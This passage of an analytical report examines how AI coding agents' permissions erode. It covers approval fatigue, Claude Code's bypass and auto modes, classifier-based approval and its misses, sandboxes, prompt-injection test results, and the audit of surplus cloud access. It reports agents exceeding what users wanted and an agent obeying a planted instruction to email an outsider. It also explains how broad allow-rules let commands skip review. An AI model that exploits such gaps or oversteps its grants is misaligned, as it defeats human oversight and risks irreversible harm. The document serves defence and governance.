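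Parkinson and colleagues suggest testing whether visible costs change what agents do by comparing agents given no information about privilege, an instruction to use less of it, visible costs, or visible costs with an enforced budget. The October tests of labels and instructions by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues cover part of this comparison but didn't include an enforced budget, so they don't show whether agents would conserve a budget or use it up halfway through a legitimate repair.

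## How approval prompts become standing permission

Some teams leave an agent with more permissions than it needs and rely on approval prompts to prevent misuse. This works only while someone reads the prompts. People who answer many prompts pay less attention over time, a problem called approval fatigue, and often look for a way to see fewer. They usually do this by approving every similar future action instead of just the one in the prompt.

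### From one approval to no prompts

Suppose an engineer runs the monitoring agent in Claude Code with a cloud credential that permits all 1,000 resource-operation pairs. The agent can read without asking, but the engineer has to approve everything else. After approving the same restart command for weeks, the engineer selects "don't ask again". The prompts return when the agent words the command slightly differently, so the engineer adds a rule allowing every command that starts with "python". When another prompt holds up an overnight job, the engineer turns off all prompts.

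The credential held 1,000 pairs throughout, so someone who checked only the agent's role would see no change. But at first the agent could use only 200 of those pairs without approval, and now it can use all of them. If the credential had held only the 240 pairs the task requires, the same shortcuts would have removed the approval check on just 40 restart permissions.

People have understandable reasons for taking these shortcuts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the survey's permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. An engineer who clicks "don't ask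 again" just to stop the prompts still saves a lasting rule. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a stable preference.

Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode skips almost all approval prompts. Anthropic's *Permission modes* recommends it only for isolated environments, and the first interactive session in this mode opens with a warning. Accepting the warning saves a setting that hides it in later sessions. A few prompts remain, such as those for commands that would delete the user's home directory, but another setting can remove those too.

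Approving a plan can have a similar effect. In plan mode, Claude Code proposes its changes before making them, and one of the approval options also switches the session to automatic approval. If the person started the session with bypass mode enabled, that option instead turns off further prompts for the session. Someone who read the plan carefully may then have approved actions that aren't in it.

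### Why a rule for Python allows almost anything

The allow-rule Bash(python:*) covers any command that starts with "python". The rest of the command can be a complete program that deletes files, sends data over the network or starts other commands. An agent that would need approval to delete a folder directly can delete it with a one-line Python program without a prompt. The rule therefore lets the agent use almost all of the account's existing permissions without approval. Rules for Node, which runs JavaScript, have the same weakness.

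People may not learn much from a prompt to approve a single command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports in the paper, 105 involved a problem with the user's review. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run automatically, in 31 the prompt was uninformative, and some reports involved both.

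*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a project. In one project, it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate. In another, the project's build instructions make the same command delete the source code and its history. A person who sees only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

Even a rule for one exact command can come to allow more. "npm test" runs whatever the project's configuration defines as its test, so an agent that can edit the configuration can change what the command does. For the monitoring agent, the company could write a restart script that accepts only the names of the 40 services, store it where the agent can't edit it, and write an allow-rule for that script alone.

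### How people answer prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The company takes this as a sign that many people click through prompts without reading them. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands. Users can also reject a safe plan because they want something different.

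The settings people save are stronger evidence of lasting access, because a saved rule approves commands that nobody has seen yet. Anthropic gives these figures, with the first dated June 2026:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow-rule by hand.
- 62% of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

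The share with a handmade rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. At that rate it would reach 100% within a year, so the growth has to slow down.

Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a handmade rule. The share of active users with a rule that in practice allows almost any command is therefore about 48% in the first case and 24% in the second.

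Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

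Experienced users may therefore supervise differently, by watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can be sensible for code edits, which people can undo, but it is a poor way to supervise deletions, because an interruption can come too late. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences. People who disliked working with the agent may also have stopped before reaching 750 sessions.

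Independent data give a somewhat lower interruption rate. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which collected coding sessions from real users, people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they used it. They more often waited for the agent to finish and then asked for corrections.

People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, perhaps because the heaviest users hear of more incidents. The sample wasn't representative, but the result gives teams little reason to expect warnings alone to make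 people read prompts.

### A classifier in place of the person

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks actions before they run. Claude Code applies the user's own rules first, and it normally lets the agent read files and edit its working folder without review. Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier.

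Anthropic designed the classifier to receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it reads. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence whether an action is allowed, and an instruction planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. In the original design, a quick filter flags suspicious actions and a slower check reconsiders them. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%.

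When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to do the task, so one mistaken block doesn't stop a long job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code also suspends rules that allow any shell command or any Python command, but keeps narrower ones. The broad rules stay in the settings file, and Anthropic says they apply again when the user leaves auto mode. An engineer who switches from auto mode to manual approval for a delicate task may therefore reactivate an old Python rule and see fewer prompts than expected.

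### Testing people against the classifier

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Approving the prompt never ran the command.

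The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only six that they stopped. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other work, and others may not have understood the commands.

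The setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work. They weren't working on their own code or real projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted. Knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made them more careful. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often an engineer would stop a dangerous command on their own company's servers.

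An earlier test used 52 real actions, collected by Anthropic, in which Claude had gone further than a user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The later test, in which it missed 11%, used clearly dangerous commands, which are easier to recognise than a helpful agent slightly exceeding its instructions. The tests also ran at different stages of the classifier's development, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show how much it improved.

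In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the history of a shared code repository. The classifier sometimes also treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action, so the software, rather than a tired user, turned a single approval into a standing rule. Under the current rules, a user who approves a blocked action has to name what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only that action.

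Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers. A language model graded the harm, and all the sessions came from accounts that had opted in to data use and had already been flagged by Anthropic's safety system, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use.

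The people in the two groups also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts that Anthropic published as marketing, includes an engineer at the software company Gusto who says he switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more dangerous work, and some of the difference between 6.3% and 2.4% comes from the work rather than from who approved the actions.

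Outside researchers Wu, Chen and colleagues found a weakness that the test with clearly dangerous commands couldn't reveal. They built tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. With five approval systems that judge only text, including auto mode, between 62.7% and 94.1% of these tasks ended in harm. The researchers ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, so the result doesn't measure how often Anthropic's own version misses such commands. But any approver that can't see what a script does can miss the harm in the same way.

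Their own system, Caper, runs the command in a disposable copy of the workspace and shows a model what changed before deciding whether to keep the result. Harm fell to 7.8% of tasks, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. Caper works for changes to local files because it can discard them. It would help less with the monitoring agent, because nobody can test a database deletion on the real cloud and then undo it.

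### Sandboxes and OpenAI's approach

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, so it still gives some protection when nobody reads the prompt or the classifier makes a mistake. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code's optional sandbox lets the agent write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders. Anthropic says sandboxed commands have no network access by default. Auto mode allows a small form of temporary elevation, in which the agent names the network addresses a command needs and, if the classifier approves them, that command alone can reach them.

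In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were also more likely to grant a request in an isolated environment. This is reasonable if the isolation holds, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a sandbox limits automatically approved actions only if someone has configured it correctly. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, since users have to configure each new capability.

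A sandbox's limits can erode as a role's can, if the team allows another address or folder each time something is blocked. By default, Claude Code also lets a sandboxed command retry outside the sandbox, and a broad allow-rule can approve the retry without a prompt. A strict setting turns off these retries, and a team that relies on the sandbox should use it.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on its sandbox by default than Claude Code does. Wu, Chen and colleagues report that Codex blocks network access by default and that, in the default sandbox, its automatic reviewer checks only requests that leave the workspace. The reviewer would therefore not check a command that deletes source code inside the workspace. Claude Code's classifier would normally check that command, though it might miss a deletion hidden in a script. Codex's approach involves fewer decisions and works well if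 the team can restore everything in the workspace from a backup.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against instructions planted in the material that agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against each of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer. Even in bypass mode, without the classifier, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the gap between the products in this test came from differences between the models. Codex's reviewer seems to have helped substantially, since attacks on the same OpenAI model succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer before Anthropic published the results.

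Neither kind of sandbox replaces a narrow cloud role. The monitoring agent has to connect to the company's cloud to do its job, and a sandbox on the engineer's computer can't make the cloud block a deletion that the credential allows.

### The defaults in late 2026

Claude Code used to ask for explicit approval before editing files or running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview that users had to turn on. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make the same change in most of its Claude apps on those plans.

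By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor with a recent version of the software. Some sessions still start with manual approval, including those on models that don't support auto mode and those in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. People who had already chosen another default generally keep it, so an engineer who made bypass mode their default may still be using it.

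In recent versions, unattended Claude Code runs start in manual mode unless someone chooses another mode. Because no one is there to approve actions, Claude Code denies any that need approval and don't already have it. This default is safe, but the team still has to deal with the denials. If the monitoring agent's restart fails overnight, the quickest fix may be an allow-rule for all Python commands. A rule for just the fixed restart script would also work, and would leave other commands blocked.

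### Does automated approval reduce erosion?

Supporters of automated approval can point out that the realistic alternative is often no approval at all. Many people had already given up on prompts, with a quarter of interactive sessions starting in bypass mode. Auto mode rarely interrupts them, doesn't need a lasting rule that allows everything, and suspends any such rule that already exists. According to Vorwerck, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's session transcripts since mid-May. Some check therefore remained, although Gusto's account doesn't include how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

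The opposing view is that a good classifier makes broad access feel safe. A team that no longer sees approval prompts has fewer reminders of how much its agent can do, and less reason to write a narrow role. The agent also works unsupervised for longer. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

More work could mean more dangerous attempts, but attempts would have to rise almost eightfold to cancel out the benefit measured in the experiment, where the testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116. Anthropic says business teams that use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, which makes such an increase look unlikely for an existing team. However, a careful reviewer who stops 95% of dangerous commands would do better than the classifier even if the number of attempts stayed the same. Anthropic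 says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

Exceptions can also build up inside the new system. Anthropic's *Auto mode config* explains that the classifier blocks actions such as writing to a team's cloud storage until someone adds the location to a trusted list. A team that keeps running into blocks can add a whole organisation's storage when the agent needs only one folder. The entry then becomes a standing permission, recorded in a settings file that an administrator who checks cloud roles may never open.

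Writing detailed rules in advance may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants' own rules blocked less overreach than having a person or a model approve each action. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the work, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

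Automated approval probably reduces erosion in the approval settings, at least for people who would otherwise turn prompts off. It doesn't narrow the agent's account, role or scope, and none of these studies measured whether teams grant broader roles once they rely on a classifier. Suppose the monitoring agent holds the broad role and attempts 100 mistaken deletions. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, people would stop about 14 and the classifier about 89, while a role without delete permission would stop all 100.

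A company that keeps human approval can check whether it works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if approvals are a formality, an agent is more autonomous than its settings suggest. It recommends measuring how long approvers take and how often they reject requests, and occasionally sending them a wrong but harmless proposal that the system will block whatever they answer. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review agents' code changes. Among those whose approval rate shifted noticeably, 65% came to approve more. It suggests rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. For the monitoring agent, the company could add a request to restart a healthy service to the real requests each month and see whether anyone refuses it.

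## Finding and removing permissions that have accumulated

Narrower grants and better approvals slow the growth of an agent's access, but they don't remove permissions it already has. To find the excess, a company has to compare the agent's permissions with the ones it uses and the ones its job requires. The two comparisons rely on different records, so a company that lacks one set can still measure part of the excess.

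### Four measures of drift

| Measure | Records needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of granted permissions used | Current permissions, and a log of every operation and the resource it touched | Permissions the agent used without needing them |
| Age of grants meant to be temporary | The start, intended end and actual removal of each grant | Surplus access that nobody ever called temporary |
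| Permissions added against permissions removed | A history of changes to roles, groups, scopes and resources | Access that was too broad from the first day |
| Gap between purpose and role | Current permissions, and a purpose statement that lists resources and operations | Work that the agent has stopped doing but that remains in its written purpose |

The share used is the number of different permissions the agent used in a period, divided by the number it holds. The result depends on whether the company tracks use by individual permission or by policy (a document that lists permissions). *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends regular use of Amazon's Access Analyzer, which shows the last-used date of each policy. If the monitoring agent gets all its access from one broad policy, that date will always be recent, even if the agent never uses most of the permissions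 inside. Gaps in the log cause the opposite error. If the log leaves out reads, all 200 read permissions look unused, even if the agent uses them.

For temporary grants, the company should measure how long each one has stayed active past its intended end. A four-hour emergency grant that is still active after 30 days is 716 hours overdue. That grant would be easy to miss in an average that includes grants that ended on time, so the company should also list the oldest ones. Grants with no end date need a separate search, for instance by looking for recorded reasons that mention a pilot or an outage.

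To compare additions with removals, the company needs to count permissions, not administrative events. One role assignment can add 760 surplus pairs, while ten careful removals may take away only ten. A log of permission changes also misses growth when someone adds servers to a group the agent can already reach, so it's safer to compare full snapshots of the agent's access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend logging changes to identities and privileges and auditing them regularly for drift. They also want agents to have no write access to logs, since an agent that can edit a log can remove evidence that an audit needs.

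A company can measure the gap between purpose and role before the agent has done anything, because the comparison doesn't require an activity log. If G is the set of permissions granted and P the set the purpose requires, the surplus is everything in G but not in P, and the missing permissions are everything in P but not in G. With the broad role, the monitoring agent has a surplus of 760 pairs and nothing missing. The method fails if the purpose statement is vague, because almost any permission fits a purpose such as "keep services healthy".

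### Access that outlives its use

A permission can be unnecessary because the agent never needed it or because it no longer needs it. *CreepScope* measures these two cases separately by counting the unnecessary permissions an agent can use at each step of a task.

Suppose a task has three steps (reading a file, changing a setting and sending a message) and each needs its own permission. If the agent gets all three permissions at the start and keeps them, it has two unnecessary ones at each step, for a total of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it gets each permission only when needed but never gives one up, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Granting permissions later halves the total, but in both cases the agent reaches the last step with two permissions it no longer needs.

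The same thing happened on a larger scale across 12 simulated workflows. The average total was 117.3 with unrestricted access, 26 when only the task's permissions were granted at the start, and 13 when they were granted one at a time. In all three cases, permissions kept after their last use accounted for 13 of the total. Only withdrawing each permission after its step reduced that amount to zero.

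The researchers also ran a small language model on a simulated email task, in which a planted instruction told it to send a second message to an outsider after the legitimate one. The agent sent the second message in all nine runs where it kept its sending permission, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and told the system exactly when each permission stopped being necessary, which a company would have to work out for itself. The results therefore show that granting permissions carefully doesn't replace removing them, but they don't measure how much stale access real agents hold.

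### What the 99.8% figure counts

Parkinson and colleagues cite two striking statistics on excess access, and both count something narrower than they seem to.

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) analysed 447,238 workflows, which are files of instructions that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test code whenever someone changes it. GitHub gives each run a temporary token, which by default could write to the repository. Developers could restrict the token with a "permissions" field in the file, but the study found this field in only 900 files, or 0.2%, and classed the other 99.8% as over-privileged. Of those 900, only 62% restricted the workflow to reading.

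The figure is therefore the share of files that left a broad default unchanged. Koishybayev and colleagues reasonably argue that testing and deployment seldom require changing the code, but some workflows do need write access. Their sample probably contains more of these than usual, because they found repositories by looking for activity from GitHub's own automation account. The files also don't show whether somebody had switched the whole repository to read-only in its settings. The sample ends in July 2021, the year GitHub introduced the finer controls, so developers had had little time to adopt them.

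These workflows had write access by default from the start, so the 99.8% figure is evidence of a widespread design fault rather than of erosion.

### What the 1% figure counts

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* is the source of the claim that cloud identities use 1% of the permissions granted to them. Parkinson and colleagues cite the claim from a Microsoft blog post (2023). The data came from more than 500 risk assessments of companies' accounts on Azure, AWS and Google Cloud. More than 60% of identities were inactive, which Microsoft defined as having used none of their permissions in 90 days.

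Microsoft doesn't explain how it calculated the 1%, and the method could change the figure greatly. Suppose one account uses 10 of its 1,000 permissions and another uses all 10 of its permissions. The average of the two percentages is 50.5%, but together the accounts use 20 of 1,010 permissions, or about 2%, because accounts with more permissions count for more in the combined figure.

Microsoft classed more than half of all identities as "super admins" with every permission on every resource, at a time when the three clouds offered over 40,000 permissions. Even an administrator who used 400 different permissions in a quarter would be using only 1% of 40,000. The percentage also falls whenever a cloud provider launches a service, because administrators automatically gain permissions they haven't used yet.

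Microsoft's figures for workload identities, which are accounts for software such as apps, containers and scripts, are more relevant to agents. These accounts used less than 5% of their permissions, and more than 80% of the accounts were inactive. Microsoft didn't count AI agents separately.

The reports from other years can't show whether matters improved. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021), based on over 150 organisations, found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions, which is a share of identities, not of permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) reports that 2% of 51,000 permissions were used, and that the 51,000 was 22% more than in 2022. That implies about 41,800 for 2022, close to the "over 40,000" that the 2023 report gives as the number of permissions available to grant. The 2% may therefore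 be the share of all kinds of permission that anyone used, so the reports don't show that use doubled from 1% to 2%.

Microsoft also had a commercial interest in these findings, because it sold a product that finds and removes unused permissions. The 2023 report ends by inviting readers to try the product, and the 2024 figures on permissions come from its customers. Companies that seek out a risk assessment may have messier access than others. The gap between granted and used permissions is so wide that a great deal of unused access almost certainly exists, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

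### A measurement of need

*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compares what cloud policies grant with what the software needs. It covers 789 real serverless applications, which run on a cloud provider's machines without the developer managing a server. Of these, 47.7% had permissions they didn't need. In 18.8%, the surplus included ways for the application to gain more privileges, and 12 applications had unused permissions that could help an attacker avoid detection.

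The 47.7% figure is probably the most useful of the three for a company estimating how common real surplus is. It is also much lower than the headlines suggest, since slightly more than half of the applications had no measured excess. Serverless applications resemble agents in acting through cloud permissions that developers chose in advance. But a conventional program follows fixed code, so its needs are fairly stable, while an agent chooses its actions as it works, so the figure may not apply to agents.

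### Does surplus access shrink over time?

All of these figures are snapshots, but Huang and Lin's *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* followed the same 18,938 workflows from December 2022 to September 2024. The share with no permissions field fell from 84.7% to 74.9%. The share that set permissions separately for each job, which GitHub recommends, rose from 6.3% to 9.5%.

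Developers were moving in the right direction, but slowly. The number of workflows without a permissions field fell 11.5% in 21 months, from 16,036 to 14,192, or about 1.7% a quarter. These were popular, active projects whose maintainers may be more attentive than most. A permissions field can also grant broad access, so not every workflow that gained one ended up with narrower permissions.

GitHub's own changes help explain the slow pace, because a safer default prevents new excess permissions without removing existing ones. The company made read-only the default for new repositories and organisations, but older repositories kept their previous setting. GitHub (2023) reported that, for this reason, a significant number of workflows still had tokens with full write access.

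Cloud roles have a similar problem. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security Policies* (2022) observes that policies may be well designed at first but deteriorate as the organisation changes, because people rarely remove dormant permissions. None of these studies followed the permissions of deployed AI agents, so it is still unclear whether agents' access grows faster than other software's.

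### An audit of the monitoring agent

Suppose the company gave the monitoring agent the broad role, with all 1,000 resource-operation pairs, and audits it after 90 days. The agent has read all 200 resources and restarted 18 of the 40 services it is responsible for, so it has used 218 of the 1,000 pairs, or 21.8%.

Removing all 782 pairs the agent didn't use would get rid of the surplus of 760, but it would also remove 22 restart permissions for services that happened not to fail. The next time one of those services failed, the system would refuse the restart, and the team would again face the problem that led to the broad role.

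A longer observation period helps less than one might expect. The agent makes about six repairs a month. If each failure is equally likely to hit any of the 40 services, the number that have never failed after a year's 72 repairs is:

40 × (39/40)^72 ≈ 6.5

Even after a full year of tracking, removing permissions based on use alone would still remove six or seven that the agent needs. A longer tracking period also means keeping more permissions the agent no longer needs, because one it last needed eleven months ago still counts as used. Permissions for rare emergencies may go unused for years because nothing has gone wrong.

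Tools that write policies from activity have the same limitation. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* notes that a policy Access Analyzer generates from recent activity may be too strict, and suggests loosening it afterwards. GitHub has a tool that monitors workflow runs and recommends the minimum permissions. If a workflow has a step that runs only for a yearly release, the tool can't observe what that step needs until the release.

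### Trimming by purpose as well as use

The company can avoid the mistake by sorting the permissions by purpose before it looks at use:

| | Within the written purpose | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| **Used in 90 days** | 218: keep | 0: investigate any that appear |
| **Not used** | 22: keep, or grant only during repairs | 760: remove |

The activity log has little effect on what the company removes here. It is mainly useful for finding where the written purpose might be wrong. If the agent had changed settings on ten resources, the owner would need to find out whether the agent's job had grown without anyone recording it or the agent had worked around a failed restart. If one of the 40 services hasn't needed a restart in two years, the owner can check whether the company still runs it.

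Of the 760 surplus pairs, the team should first remove the 200 that allow deletions and the 200 that allow exports, because their misuse is hardest to reverse. It can then remove the 200 that allow changes to settings, followed by the 160 that allow restarts. If the team can make only one change this week, removing the deletion and export permissions would eliminate just over half of the surplus and most of the danger.

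Teams often leave a role alone because they fear breaking something. The 2022 work on cloud policies left the existing policies unedited to avoid introducing errors, and added a narrower policy so that a request succeeds only if both allow it. A team that does this can undo a mistake in seconds by relaxing the added policy. But the broad grant remains underneath, and all 760 surplus pairs return if someone later deletes the restriction. Once a few weeks have passed without a wrongly refused action, the team should replace the old role.

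A few weeks without problems won't prove that the new role is complete, for the same reason that 90 days of activity didn't. The team can test the 22 unused restart permissions on disposable copies of the services.

### How surplus builds up between reviews

A single clean-up doesn't last if new surplus keeps arriving. Suppose various quick fixes give the monitoring agent 100 unneeded pairs each quarter, and a review at the end of the quarter removes a fraction r of whatever surplus it finds. If E is the surplus just before one review, the surplus just before the next is:

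E(next) = (1 − r) × E + 100

The surplus stops growing when each review removes the 100 pairs added that quarter, so r × E = 100 and E = 100/r. If each review removes 25% of the surplus, the surplus before each review levels off at 400 pairs. An agent that starts with no surplus has 100 unneeded pairs before the first review, 175 before the second, 273 before the fourth and 360 before the eighth.

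Without removals, the surplus grows by 100 pairs a quarter until nothing is left to grant. The monitoring agent can have at most 760 unneeded pairs, so it would hold every possible pair before the end of the second year.

Weak reviews can also leave the agent with full access, even if the company holds every review on schedule. The surplus stays below 760 pairs only if r, the share of the surplus that each review removes, is greater than 100/760, or about 13%. If reviews remove 10%, the agent eventually has all 1,000 pairs before each review and loses 76, which the next quarter's fixes put back. GitHub workflows without a permissions field disappeared at 1.7% a quarter, far below 13%, although that is a different kind of change.

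The company can also use the formula to compare remedies. Either halving the number of unneeded additions or doubling the share that reviews remove would cut the surplus from 400 to 200, and doing both would cut it to 100. Monthly reviews would cut it to about 133 if each one still removed 25%, but the benefit would disappear if people rushed because the reviews came more often.

Real surplus permissions are less uniform than those in the model. Reviewers remove the obvious cases first and leave the permissions nobody understands. If 10 of every 100 additions are permissions no reviewer will remove, these accumulate indefinitely and would number 200 after five years, on top of nearly 360 others. A careless review can also lead to more additions. If it removes one of the 22 restart permissions and the blocked team restores the broad role, the surplus immediately returns to 760.

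### Who should remove access

The named owner is best placed to act, having approved the agent's purpose and being able to tell when it has changed. When an owner changes jobs or leaves, the company should transfer the agent to a new owner the same day, or suspend it if nobody will take it. Microsoft advises companies to inventory their agents and remove broad roles within 30 to 90 days, before they expand deployments.

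Owners also have a reason to keep too many permissions, since people complain only when access is missing. The company can correct for this by changing what happens when an owner doesn't respond.

Suppose a review covers all 1,000 of the monitoring agent's pairs, and the owner deals correctly with half of the needed permissions and half of the surplus ones but ignores the rest. If the review keeps ignored permissions by default, 380 surplus pairs remain. If it removes them, all the surplus is gone, but so are 120 permissions the agent needs. The better rule is to remove by default only permissions outside the written purpose. This removes all 760 surplus pairs and keeps the 240 needed ones, even if the owner never answers. An owner who wants to keep an exception has to give a reason and an end date.

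Owners accept removals more readily when access requests get fast answers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent will need a removed permission. If the team can get it back in one hour, the expected delay is 3 minutes. If it takes two weeks, or 80 working hours, the expected delay is 4 hours, and the owner will sensibly resist losing anything that might be useful. Permissions inside the written purpose shouldn't require a new approval, because the owner has already agreed to them.

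### Re-approval when the work changes

A fixed schedule is a poor way to decide when to review an agent's access. Microsoft recommends mandatory re-approval when a workflow changes materially, but leaves companies to decide what counts as a material change. For the monitoring agent, reasonable triggers would be a new operation, group of resources, tool, credential, or kind of data. The end of a task should also be a trigger, so that the owner removes the role granted for it without waiting for the next review.

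A scenario in the six agencies' guidance suggests that a company should also re-approve an agent's access when other agents start to act on its output. In the scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate. The agent's permissions never changed, but their misuse could do more harm as more systems depended on the agent.

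The owner should review the whole role each time, not just the requested addition, because, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, individually reasonable additions can add up to excessive access. Their design would also propose unused baseline permissions for the owner to remove. *Always-On Agents* reports that research systems almost never check whether the authority behind an action was still current when the agent acted. A company could make that check if it recorded each re-approval with its date and the purpose it covered.

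### Do periodic access reviews work?

Microsoft and the six agencies both recommend regular reviews or audits, but neither gives figures on how much surplus access these reviews remove. The evidence of approval fatigue with permission prompts suggests that some access reviewers will also start approving access without checking it. The effect may be weaker for access reviews because they happen only a few times a year and nobody is waiting for the answer, though a long list can still tire a reviewer in one sitting.

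If the owner has to confirm each of the monitoring agent's 1,000 pairs, at 10 seconds each, the review takes almost three hours, and few people would read to the end. Sorting the pairs by purpose first reduces the review to four questions: whether the agent needs to restart anything beyond the 40 services, change settings, delete resources or export data. The owner can answer all four in a few minutes, and each answer covers 160 to 200 pairs.

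Companies often track the share of access reviews that people complete on time, but a manager can score 100% on this measure by clicking "confirm all" every time. The number of permissions removed is more informative, though a low number could mean either that reviewers were careless or that access was already narrow.

A company can test access reviewers by planting dummy entries on the review list, much as it can test people who answer approval prompts by planting requests. The agent never receives the dummy permissions, and the share that reviewers remove is a direct estimate of r. If reviewers remove 5 of 20 dummy entries, the estimate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 49%. At the low end, the monitoring agent would end up with all 1,000 pairs despite the reviews, and at the high end its surplus would settle at about 200. The company would therefore need to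 repeat the test over several reviews, with different reviewers, before relying on the result.

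## Judging whether erosion caused an incident

After an agent does damage, an investigator may find that it had more access than it needed. That alone doesn't show that erosion was the cause. The access may have been too broad from the first day, or the agent may have done the damage with a permission it really needed. Four questions separate these possibilities:

1. What access did the agent get at first?
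2. Did anyone widen it later, and if so, who and why?
3. Did the harmful action use the part they added?
4. Would a narrower grant have stopped it?

Suppose the monitoring agent started with 200 read permissions, and the owner later allowed it to restart 40 resources. During an outage, an engineer gave it the broad role with all 1,000 resource-operation pairs, and nobody revoked it. If the agent then deletes a database, erosion contributed. The engineer's grant added the permission to delete, the task never required it, and the cloud would have blocked the deletion if the agent had held only the earlier 240 pairs. If the agent instead restarts a healthy database among the 40 resources, erosion didn't contribute, even though the agent had 760 surplus pairs. It already had permission for that restart before the outage.

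The narrower grant in this comparison is the smallest one that would have let the agent do the job it had at the time of the incident. Going back to read-only access would have prevented the mistaken restart, but it would also have prevented every useful restart.

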